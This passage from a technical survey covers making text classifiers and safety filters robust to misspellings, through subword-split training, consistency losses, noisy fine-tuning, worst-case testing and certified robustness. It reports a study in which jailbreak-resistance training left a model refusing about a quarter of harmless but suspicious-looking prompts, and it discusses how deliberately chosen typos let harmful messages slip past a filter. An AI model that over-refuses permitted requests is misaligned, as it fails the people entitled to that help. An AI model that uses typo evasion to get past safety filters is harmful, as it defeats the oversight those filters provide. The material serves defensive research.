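The other approach uses the gradient to rank the candidates, so the model doesn't have to run on each. Cohen and colleagues list every string z one character away from x and choose the one with the largest g · (E(z) − E(x)), where E gives the embedding vectors of a string. The subtraction needs two sequences of the same shape, so the program must pad or combine the vectors when an edit changes the number of tokens. Their table has no row for random typos, so we can't tell from it how much the gradient contributed to the gain.

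An older method avoids the problem of length by averaging. Park, Sung and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation*, keep the spelling correct and use the gradient to choose a harmful split. For each candidate split of a word, they average the vectors of its pieces. Each split then has one vector, however many pieces it contains, and its score is

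g · (average for the candidate − average for the standard split)

In an invented example with vectors of two numbers, g = (0.6, −0.8) and the single token "doctor" is at (0.2, 0.9). If the pieces of doct + or average (0.4, 0.3), the difference is (0.2, −0.6) and the score is 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.60. If the pieces of do + ct + or average (0.3, 0.7), the score is 0.22. The program trains on doct + or because it has the higher score. It chooses splits this way for a random selection of the words in each sentence and leaves the others in their standard split.

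The translation models were not trained on typos, but the method still helped them translate text containing typos. The table gives BLEU scores for French-to-English translation after random character deletions, replacements and insertions.

| Share of words altered | Standard splits | Random splits | Splits chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.5 |
| 10% | 30.7 | 33.2 | 34.8 |
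| 30% | 20.3 | 23.3 | 28.7 |
| 50% | 11.4 | 14.7 | 21.8 |

This is stronger evidence that split training can help with misspellings than the small *TokSuite* test described earlier. But the advantage over random splits was much smaller on real Reddit posts. In four comparisons without further training on such posts, split training scored between 0.4 BLEU worse and 0.9 BLEU better than random splits.

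*Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation* (Park, Kim and Kang, 2021) replaces whole tokens instead. Its method, VAT-D, picks a quarter of the tokens at random, uses a second language model to generate ten possible replacements for each, and chooses among them using the gradient. The number of tokens stays the same, so the subtraction always works, but the method can't imitate a typo that turns one token into two.

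VAT-D doesn't need the correct answer. It looks for the replacements that move the model's output furthest from its output for the original text. At the start of the search, the two texts are identical, so the difference between their outputs is zero. This is its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and gives no direction for the search. VAT-D avoids this by sharpening the original output, which makes high probabilities higher. At the setting for topic classification, (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.988, 0.012). The two outputs then differ slightly, so the gradient is no longer zero and gives a direction.

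On news topics with ten labelled examples per class, VAT-D reached 86.2% accuracy, while choosing at random from the same ten candidates gave 83.8%. With 2,500 examples per class, the figures were 92.3% and 91.8%. Choosing by gradient seems worthwhile mainly when labelled data is scarce. The study did not test misspelled text.

### Adding a consistency loss

Training on labelled typos teaches the model the right answer for each altered text. A consistency loss adds a penalty when its outputs for the clean and altered texts differ. With P for the output on clean text and Q for the output on altered text, the combined objective is

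total = L(P, y) + L(Q, y) + λ × KL(P‖Q)

where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln( P(i)/Q(i) ), and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to pick out messages about appointments. For "Can the doctor see me today?" it gives "appointment" and "other" the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. For the same message with "doctro", it gives 0.4 and 0.6. The correct answer is "appointment", so the terms are:

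- clean loss: −ln 0.9 = 0.105
- altered loss: −ln 0.4 = 0.916
- divergence: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) = 0.551

With λ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.105 + 0.916 + 0.276 = 1.297. With λ = 0, the model trains on both texts without the consistency term. If λ is very large, matching outputs count for more than correct ones, and the easiest way for the model to produce matching outputs is to give every message the same output.

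The divergence shrinks if Q moves towards P, as intended, but it also shrinks if P moves towards Q, which is undesirable. The derivatives with respect to the raw score for "appointment" (the number the model turns into a probability) show both effects. For the altered text, the label loss pushes this score up with a strength of 0.6, and the divergence adds 0.5λ. For the clean text, the label loss pushes the score up with a strength of only 0.1, because the answer is already nearly right, while the divergence pushes it down with a strength of 0.23λ. If λ is above about 0.43, this training step makes the model less sure of a correct answer on clean text.

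A stop-gradient prevents this. It treats P as a fixed target, so the divergence term only changes Q. Another option is to take P from a frozen copy of the original model, as LEAF does with its vectors, so the target can't drift during training.

Wang, Ruder and Neubig (2021), in *Multi-view Subword Regularization*, applied the combined objective to different splits of the same string. Their formula shows no stop-gradient. It also halves the two label losses, so their λ values of 0.2 for multilingual BERT and 0.6 for XLM-R, another multilingual model, correspond to 0.4 and 1.2 in the formula above. They fine-tuned the models in English and tested them in many languages. Multilingual BERT's average score over five tasks was 67.3 with standard splits, 68.0 with random splits, and 68.8 with the full objective. Removing the consistency loss from the full objective lowered the score by 0.6 points,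 to 68.2. The method roughly doubled the computation needed for fine-tuning, because the model has to process every example twice.

The loss on standard splits was essential for answering questions about a passage. Without it, the score on one such task fell from 66.3 to 25.0, probably because the model had learned to mark answers only in randomly split text. A model trained only on misspelled text could have the same trouble with correctly spelled text.

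Somewhat lower confidence on clean text may even be useful. Wang and colleagues found that their method helped most on examples where the model's confidence was low, and they think the consistency loss works partly by reducing overconfidence.

### What to compare

A filter's outputs for clean and altered messages are simple to compare because both are probabilities over the same few classes, however many tokens each message has.

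A consistency loss is harder to apply to a generator, because the model may answer the clean question with "Yes, the doctor is in" and the altered one with "The doctor is in today". Both answers are fine, but they differ at almost every position when compared word by word. To avoid this, the developer can have the model answer the clean prompt, append that answer to both prompts, and compare the model's next-token probabilities at each position in the answer.

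A simpler version trains the model to produce the fixed answer after the altered prompt, with the loss

−Σ log p( yₜ | altered prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

This loss, averaged over many answers from a frozen clean model, equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so it trains the model in the same direction without storing full probability distributions. It still gives every word of the answer equal weight. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) notes that consistency methods usually treat the generated answer as a whole. This can be a limitation in a long reply about a prescription, for example, where a wrong dose matters more than a changed greeting.

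*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the simpler version to prompts with an added cue, such as a user's remark favouring a wrong answer. The model learned to answer as it would have without the remark. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, resisted the wrong suggestion 62% of the time before training and 74% after.

They also tried comparing hidden states, which gave almost the same result (73%). The penalty was the squared distance between the hidden states for the two prompts, with those for the clean prompt held fixed. Applying it at every position made training unstable, so they applied it only to the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts.

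That rule would only partly work for typos. Suppose "The doctor is here" has four tokens and "The doctro is here" has five, because "doctro" splits into doct + ro. Counting from the end, the program can match "here" and "is" and compare their hidden states, but it has no match for the misspelled word. If the typo is in the last word, the rule leaves almost nothing to compare.

Matching spans of characters would let the loss include the misspelled word. The program that makes the typo has the positions of the characters that came from "doctor", so it can look up which tokens cover them. The loss could then compare the hidden state at "ro", the last piece of the misspelled word, with the one at "doctor", because the model seems to put a word back together at its last piece. This is only a suggestion, and someone would have to test whether training with it is stable.

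The table shows how little of this work deals with misspelled text.

| Study | What training makes consistent | Character edits in training | Character edits in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (splits) | Predictions for two splits of one string | No | No |
| Park and colleagues (VAT-D) | Predictions before and after replacing tokens | No | No |
| Irpan and colleagues | Answers or hidden states with and without a cue | None described | None described |
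| Abad Rocamora and colleagues (LEAF) | Vectors of clean and edited captions | Yes | Yes |

LEAF is therefore the best evidence that consistency training works for typos. However, it trained encoders that turn a caption into a single vector, and nothing in the table shows that models that write long answers would benefit as much.

### Training language models on noisy text

Tao and colleagues, whose measurements of character noise and dropped words appeared earlier, continued training several language models on noisy text without a consistency loss. They then compared the models' next-token probabilities for clean and altered text. With 10% of characters replaced, the training reduced the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two from 0.30 to 0.17.

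Training on text with missing words gave the same 0.17, which makes it doubtful that training on misspellings caused the improvement. The two averages cover different numbers of models (nine and six), and no model was trained for equally long on clean text for comparison, so further training of any kind might explain part of the drop. A low divergence also doesn't prove that a model handles typos well, since a model that ignored its input would score zero.

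Accuracy on a task is a better test. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on clean or noisy examples from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and AG News, a set of news articles labelled with one of four topics. Each cell shows accuracy (in %) after training on clean examples, then after training on noisy ones.

| Characters replaced | 7B, SST-2 | 7B, AG News | 1.5B, SST-2 | 1.5B, AG News |
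|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91 → 91 | 76 → 72 | 90 → 87 | 67 → 68 |
| 5% | 88 → 89 | 78 → 73 | 85 → 83 | 68 → 65 |
| 10% | 83 → 88 | 76 → 73 | 79 → 77 | 67 → 69 |
| 20% | 71 → 77 | 76 → 71 | 71 → 68 | 62 → 67 |
| 30% | 55 → 74 | 61 → 66 | 57 → 62 | 46 → 59 |

The paper highlights the larger model's results on SST-2, with gains of 5, 6 and 19 points at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. It describes clean accuracy as essentially unchanged, which is true of only two of the four columns. In the other two, clean accuracy fell by 3 and 4 points, and the model trained on noise stayed behind at every noise rate up to 20%.

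The largest gains come when 30% of characters are replaced, a rate few users would reach because it damages about 83% of five-letter words. A 5% rate damages 23% of them, which is already a lot of typos, and at that rate noisy training lowered accuracy in three of the four columns. A service whose users make ordinary mistakes might therefore get worse results from this training.

Adding noise late in training also caused problems. In one trial, Tao and colleagues updated only the last four layers of a finished model. At a learning rate of 0.00001, its task accuracy fell to nearly zero. A rate ten times lower preserved clean accuracy but gained only 5 to 8 points on SST-2. Models that were already fairly stable under noise didn't improve. A developer should therefore measure a model's robustness first, because there may be little left to gain.

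### When the training backfires

Some edits change the correct label. If a program turns "The clinic is now open" into "The clinic is not open" and keeps the old label, the model learns to ignore the word "not". VAT-D has a similar weakness, because a language model asked to fill the gap in "The clinic is now ___" may well suggest "closed". Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a study in which token replacements changed the meaning of 56.5% of the altered texts.

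When LEAF allowed any character edit during training, the model's accuracy at naming the contents of pictures fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, although the training had only changed how it read captions. If "cat" may become "car", the model learns to give the two captions the same vector and can no longer tell pictures of cats from pictures of cars. LEAF therefore rejects any edit that creates a new English word. This kept most of the accuracy on pictures and still made the model more robust to typos.

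However, the rule excludes slips like "form" for "from", so the model isn't trained on them. It also doesn't protect numbers, because changing "15 mg" to "75 mg" creates no new word. A developer should exclude digits from the changes, and names too if they matter to the task.

Training can also help only with the kinds of edit it included. Tao and colleagues trained sentence-embedding models on pairs of clean and misspelled sentences. With 10% of characters replaced, the models kept 59% of their quality, up from 52%, but the training did not help when words were missing. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise worked just as well against misspellings and also kept the models stable when words were missing. A mixture is therefore the safer choice, and the test should include at least one kind of edit that was not in the training.

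Training on several kinds of edit doesn't improve detection equally for all of them. David and colleagues trained their probe, the small classifier inside a language model described earlier, on four kinds of small change near the end of a message. It then caught 95.7% of malicious messages with a typo in the last word but only 93.8% of those with a slash in place of the final full stop, though both were among the changes it had trained on. An average over several kinds of edit would hide that difference.

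A consistency loss can also teach the model to give the same wrong answer to both versions of a message. Suppose the appointment classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 on the clean message and 0.6 on the misspelled one. It classifies only the misspelled message correctly, but the divergence pulls that output towards 0.2. At λ = 1, this pull exactly cancels the push from the correct label. Without labels, nothing opposes the pull, and the model learns to misclassify both messages.

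This would be a serious problem for a filter like those in the Chinese benchmark, which chose the wrong label for about half of the clean texts. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method can make a model consistently unsafe, so they trained only on prompts where its original behaviour was safe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites Africa and Mani's finding that such training can worsen a model's existing faults. Before training a filter this way, a developer should drop the examples it gets wrong on clean text or supply the correct labels for them.

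Training a model only on prompts it should refuse can make it refuse harmless ones too. After Irpan and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep refusing harmful requests whatever text surrounded them, it complied with 2.9% of such requests in one test, down from 67.8%. But it also answered only 73% of a set of 105 harmless prompts written to look suspicious, down from 98%. They expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would fix this, but didn't test it. For the same reason, a filter trained on misspelled harmful messages also needs misspelled harmless ones, or it may learn to treat bad spelling as a sign of harm.

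### Training the filter and the model together

All these methods train one model at a time. Making only the main model more robust can increase the joint share, which is the share of altered messages that the filter misses and the model understands. In the earlier example, the filter missed 40% of altered messages, the model understood 90%, and failures were independent, so the joint share was 36%. If training raises the model's understanding to 98%, the joint share rises to 39.2%. If the filter's miss rate also falls to 20%, the joint share drops to 19.6%.

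One proposal is to let the main model help choose the filter's training examples:

1. Make a number of random edits to each labelled message, harmful or harmless.
2. Ask the main model to write each edited message in standard spelling, and estimate the probability r that it recovers the original.
3. Multiply r by the filter's loss on the edited message, and keep the edit with the highest product.
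4. Train the filter on the clean and edited messages with the combined objective.

Multiplying by r keeps the filter from being trained on text that nobody could read. If the model recovers an edited message with probability 0.95 and the filter's loss is 0.916, the product is 0.87. If the filter's loss is 2 but the model recovers the message only one time in ten, the product is 0.2, and the program ignores that edit. This step should also reject many edits that change the meaning. If an edit turns "now" into "not", for example, the model would write out "not" and fail to recover the original.

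The main model could be trained with its own consistency loss, using the fixed answers described above. Training the filter first would make sense, because otherwise the model could get better at reading misspelled messages while the filter still misses them.

None of the studies described here trained a filter and a main model together. David and colleagues came closest by training a probe on the main model's hidden states for altered text, but they kept the main model fixed. A proper test would compare this scheme with a filter trained on the same number of random typos, measuring the joint share and the false-alarm rate on real misspelled messages, including kinds of error that neither model had trained on. The main model is also an imperfect judge of meaning. If it misreads a kind of spelling that people read easily, the filter is not trained on that spelling and could miss it after the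 service switches to a better main model that reads it correctly.

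## Testing the worst case and proving bounds

Training on typos can raise a filter's average accuracy, but an average over random typos is a poor guide to how the filter would do against someone who picks the typo on purpose. "The doctor is here" has 998 variants one edit away. Suppose a filter gets ten of them wrong. Testing variants at random would put its accuracy on this message at about 99%, even though a deliberate opponent needs only one of the ten to defeat it.

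Worst-case accuracy counts a message as correct only if the model gets every allowed version right:

W(k) = share of test messages x for which f(enc(x′)) = y for every x′ with e(x, x′) ≤ k and M(x′) = M(x)

Here f returns a label and y is the correct one. The message above would count as a failure. Steger and colleagues compared random splits with the worst ones and found that the gap between random and chosen changes can be very large.

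A program can't evaluate M, so most studies drop the last condition and include every string within k edits. This makes their figures too pessimistic, because they mark a model as wrong even when it rightly changes its answer after "now" becomes "not". Most also use Levenshtein distance, which counts an insertion, deletion or substitution as one edit but a swap of adjacent letters as two, so a guarantee for one edit to "doctor" doesn't cover "doctro".

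### Why exhaustive search fails

The table counts the different strings that one or two Levenshtein edits can make from "doctor", using only the 26 small letters.

| Length of the result | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 616 |
| 6 | 150 | 9,875 |
| 7 | 176 | 22,500 |
| 8 | – | 17,701 |
| Total | 332 | 50,707 |

The one-edit column includes 6 deletions and 6 × 25 substitutions. Inserting any of 26 letters in any of 7 places gives 182 results, but 6 of these are duplicates because doubling a letter gives the same string whether the new letter goes before or after the old one. A third edit raises the total into the millions. If any of Unicode's more than 150,000 characters is allowed, a single edit gives about two million results.

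Exhaustive checking is harder for whole messages. In *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) tried every possible one-character edit on items from the AG-News topic dataset. An item had up to 85,686 variants, and checking them all took one small model an average of 29 seconds per item. Checking every combination of two edits was impractical, because an item with 40,000 one-edit variants has roughly 800 million two-edit variants, which would take about a week to check at the same speed.

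Developers therefore use programs that search for harmful edits without trying every possible edit. If the program finds one, the model has failed on that message. If it finds none, it may have missed one, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on W(k). For one edit on AG-News, the search gave an accuracy of 62.20% and the full check gave 62.07%, so the search missed almost nothing. For two edits, the search gave 46.47%, and nobody knows how much it missed.

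A search can also fail by running out of time. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) gave each search ten minutes and counted a timeout as a success for the model. On their longest articles, every run of one search program against their protected model timed out, so the model's accuracy under that search was 93.2%, the same as on clean text.

### A test plan

Since exhaustive search is impossible, a developer needs a test that would expose most weaknesses with reasonable effort. This plan should work for a service with a filter in front of a main model.

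1. List the kinds of edit used in training, and keep at least one other kind for the test.
2. Collect real messages, harmful and harmless, in every language the service handles, and report each language separately.
3. Make about 20 altered copies of each message and store them with the clean original.
4. Show a sample of the copies, without the originals, to people who read the language well, and ask them to write out the intended message. Remove the kinds of edit that they misread.
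5. Run the filter and the main model on every clean and altered version. Record the filter's miss rate, false-alarm rate and flip rate, the share of messages the model understands, and the joint miss rate.
6. For each message, also record the worst result among its copies.
7. Repeat the test after any change to the tokeniser, the normaliser or either model.

Step 6 can change the results a great deal. If a filter fails on 1% of altered copies and the failures are independent, about 18% of messages will have at least one failure among their 20 copies. The worst joint result has to come from a single copy, because the model may be unable to read the copy that gets past the filter.

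For step 7, a developer can start by running only the new tokeniser on the stored messages and comparing its output with the old tokeniser's. This takes seconds and shows which messages are now tokenised differently. If only the tokeniser or normaliser has changed and a message's tokens and their ids are the same as before, its old result still holds.

*perturber*, the October 2026 service mentioned earlier, can do much of step 3. It offers 68 edits, including typos, missing apostrophes, look-alike characters and stray spaces. It applies one edit per call, so combining two edits takes two calls, and their order matters. Capitalising the words of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives "Helloworld". Each edit has a label showing whether an ordinary user could plausibly produce it without changing the meaning, so a tester can leave out edits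 that don't qualify.

That mark doesn't replace the human check in step 4. The developer of the service had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judge whether the edits preserved meaning, using only six starting texts. For edits meant to preserve meaning, it agreed that they did 67% of the time on average. It also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is almost certainly a different question. The judge gave character edits a low score, and the paper attributes this to how much they change the surface. But the judge is also a language model, so it may have misread altered words that a person would recognise.

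The same study gives a good reason for storing pairs. Replacing words with ones they are often confused with, such as "their" with "there", hardly changed any model's overall accuracy on a set of science questions. Yet about fifty answers changed for each model, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

### Voting on shortened copies

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated edit distance alters a given prediction. It gives a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, while a search gives an upper limit. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that a certified prediction is safe but an uncertified one may be safe too.

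CERT-ED gets its certificates from a vote. It deletes each word of a message with a fixed probability, typically 90%, and has a classifier label what remains. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common label. If someone replaces one word, about 90% of the shortened copies won't contain it and will be the same as they would have been for the original message, so only the other 10% of the votes can change.

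With r replaced words, a copy contains none of them with probability pʳ, so at most 1 − pʳ of the votes can change. In the worst case they all move from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between the two by 2(1 − pʳ). If the winner has a share μ₁ and the runner-up μ₂, the label is safe as long as

μ₁ − μ₂ > 2(1 − pʳ)

Solving for r gives a certified radius of log base p of 1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2, rounded down. For example, if p = 0.9 and the shares are 0.90 and 0.05, the gap is 0.85. Replacing five words can narrow it by 0.82 and replacing six by 0.94, so the radius is five. Huang and colleagues prove that inserting or deleting words never does more damage than replacing them, so the same radius covers all three kinds of edit.

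They tested this on RoBERTa after training it on shortened text. The last column follows from the formula because the largest possible gap, from a unanimous vote, is 1.

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Ordinary accuracy | CERT-ED accuracy | Median radius, in words | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
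| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (satire) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

On the spam and LUN datasets, at least half of the texts reached the highest radius the method allows, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Spam evidently contains so many telltale words that a random tenth of them is enough to identify it. The results for film reviews were much worse, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a single word such as "not" often decides whether a review is positive.

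A certificate with a radius of one word guarantees that replacing any single word leaves the label unchanged, even if "now" becomes "not". For some tasks this is the wrong guarantee. Short messages are also a problem. At a deletion rate of 90%, about 66% of the copies of "The doctor is here" contain no words at all, so the vote mostly reflects the label the classifier gives an empty message. A developer can lower the rate, but at 50% or below the radius is always zero.

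*AdaptDel*, by Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel* — no fixed rate is needed.

The method deletes a larger share of the words in long messages than in short ones, so that roughly the same number remain. On four datasets this raised the average radius by over 50%, and accuracy on clean text fell by at most two points. The paper also reports that the number of altered texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra word of radius multiplies that number by several million, so this growth amounts to four or five more words.

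The vote takes a lot of computation. Both studies ran the classifier 1,000 times to choose the label and another 4,000 times to certify it. The result also depends on a random sample, so each certificate holds with only 95% confidence.

### Limiting the effect of each character

LipsLev, the method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in January 2025, needs only one run and involves no chance. It limits how fast a classifier's scores can change. Let g(x) be the margin, the score of the winning label minus the score of the runner-up. If one character edit can change the margin by at most G, then

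certified radius = g(x) / G, rounded down

With a margin of 2.3 and G = 1, no two edits can change the label.

The difficulty is finding G. The classifier is a small convolutional network, which turns each character into a vector, combines the vectors in a sliding window of five or ten characters, adds up the results and computes a score for each label. Each step can enlarge a difference in its input by a limited factor, and G is the product of these factors:

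G = (largest change in a character's vector) × (sum of the sizes of the window's weights) × (distance between the two labels' weights)

Ordinary training makes this product far too large. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, G was between 129 and 2,850, and the method could not certify anything. LipsLev therefore divides each step by its own factor during training, which keeps G at 1 or below.

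The table gives the version of the model with the best proven result for one edit on each dataset.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | One edit: exact | One edit: proven | Two edits: search | Two edits: proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

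For AG-News, the true worst-case accuracy under two edits is between 13.93% and 46.47%. For one edit, the proof covers less than two thirds of the items that are actually safe. The proven accuracy for Fake-News is much closer to the true worst case, but that result is based on 50 long articles. Longer texts were easier to certify on the other datasets too, probably because one character matters less in them.

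The method is much faster than checking every edit, taking about a hundredth of a second to certify an AG-News item instead of 29 seconds. However, its classifier is less accurate, getting 75% of AG-News right compared with about 95% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier.

Proven accuracy can also mislead when reported alone. In one experiment on SST-2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues penalised a large G so heavily that the model gave nearly every sentence the same label. Its proven accuracy was 55.7%, several times higher than LipsLev's, because a model whose output doesn't depend on its input is perfectly stable. Developers should always compare proven accuracy with the accuracy of giving every input the most common label.

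### From tokens to characters

The two methods count different things. LipsLev's radius is in characters and CERT-ED's, in these experiments, is in words separated by spaces. Other certificates count tokens. To compare them, let R be the certified radius in some unit and c the largest number of units that one character edit can change. The guarantee in characters is then at least

R / c, rounded down

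| Unit | Largest change from one character edit (c) | Characters guaranteed if R = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Character | 1 | 6 |
| Word between spaces | 2 | 3 |
| UTF-8 byte | 4 | 1 |
| Subword, with the toy vocabulary for "revolution" | at least 8 | 0 |

For words, c is 2 because an edit can add or remove a space. Turning "doctor" into "doc tor" replaces one word and inserts another. Any number of edits to one word counts as a single change if none of them adds or removes a space, so a radius of one word covers "doctro" and any worse garbling of "doctor".

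Subword tokenisers are the difficult case because one wrong letter can change many tokens. The misspelling "revolutian" turned one token into eight, so a certificate for six token edits wouldn't cover it. A guarantee has to use the maximum number of tokens per changed character, so the average that Tao and colleagues reported doesn't help.

A developer can find that maximum for a particular message by making every possible one-character edit and running only the tokeniser, which takes much less computation than running the model. If no edit changes more than R tokens, the certificate covers them all. Doubling the maximum doesn't give a safe bound for two edits, because the second edit starts from an already altered message, where it may change more tokens than any single edit to the original could.

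Huang and colleagues point out that CERT-ED can also delete single characters, which would give a radius measured directly in characters. But deleting 90% of the characters in "The doctor is here" leaves about two, and their experiments deleted only whole words.

CERT-ED still does well on AG-News when converted this way. A radius of two words covers any single character edit, and at least half of the items have that radius. LipsLev proves robustness to any single character edit for 38.80% of items, counting only correct predictions, though its proof, unlike CERT-ED's, doesn't depend on a random sample.

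A normaliser that runs first adds another conversion, because the certificate then applies to the cleaned text, where one typed character can become several. NFKC turns ½ into three characters, so inserting it uses up three edits of a character-level radius. LipsLev's proof covers only characters that have a vector in the model, and its alphabet came from the characters in each dataset. A Cyrillic о that never appeared in the dataset is outside the proof unless the cleaning step replaces it first.

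### Certificates for large language models

There seems to be no published certificate that covers a large language model's written answers under character edits. The closest work certifies classification labels. *CluCERT* (2025) is designed for large language models used as classifiers, but it measures changes by the number of tokens replaced between sequences of equal length. If the tokens are subwords, its guarantee doesn't cover a typo that turns the single token "doctor" into "doct" + "ro", because the altered sequence is longer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of methods that limit how fast a model's output can change, presents LipsLev as the method for edit distance on text.

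Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why LipsLev doesn't extend easily to such models. No one has a useful bound on how much a one-character edit can change a subword tokeniser's output, and the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, has no finite G in its standard form. Dropping the tokeniser would remove only the first obstacle, and transformers that read single characters have done poorly on some classification tasks.

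CERT-ED's voting method works with any classifier, so in principle it could use a large language model. The obvious barrier is that each message needs thousands of runs. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce that number by calibrating a quick test that predicts whether the full certificate would hold, which requires no new training. On photographs, certification then took one run instead of 1,950, although choosing the label by vote still took another 50. The share of images certified fell from 70% to 56%.

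The test that needs less computation gives a weaker guarantee. The rate at which it approves predictions that an edit has flipped is at most, say, 5% over many inputs, but there is no guarantee for any single message. The guarantee also assumes that the unaltered inputs resemble those used for calibration. Someone trying to get past a filter chooses the message as well as the typo, so this assumption may fail for the attacks the filter is meant to stop.

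Even a full certificate offers only a limited guarantee when a service uses it on live messages. The service receives only the altered text. If that text has a certified radius of two and the writer made at most two edits, the filter would have given the original the same label. That label may still be wrong, and the certificate doesn't cover how the main model will process the message.
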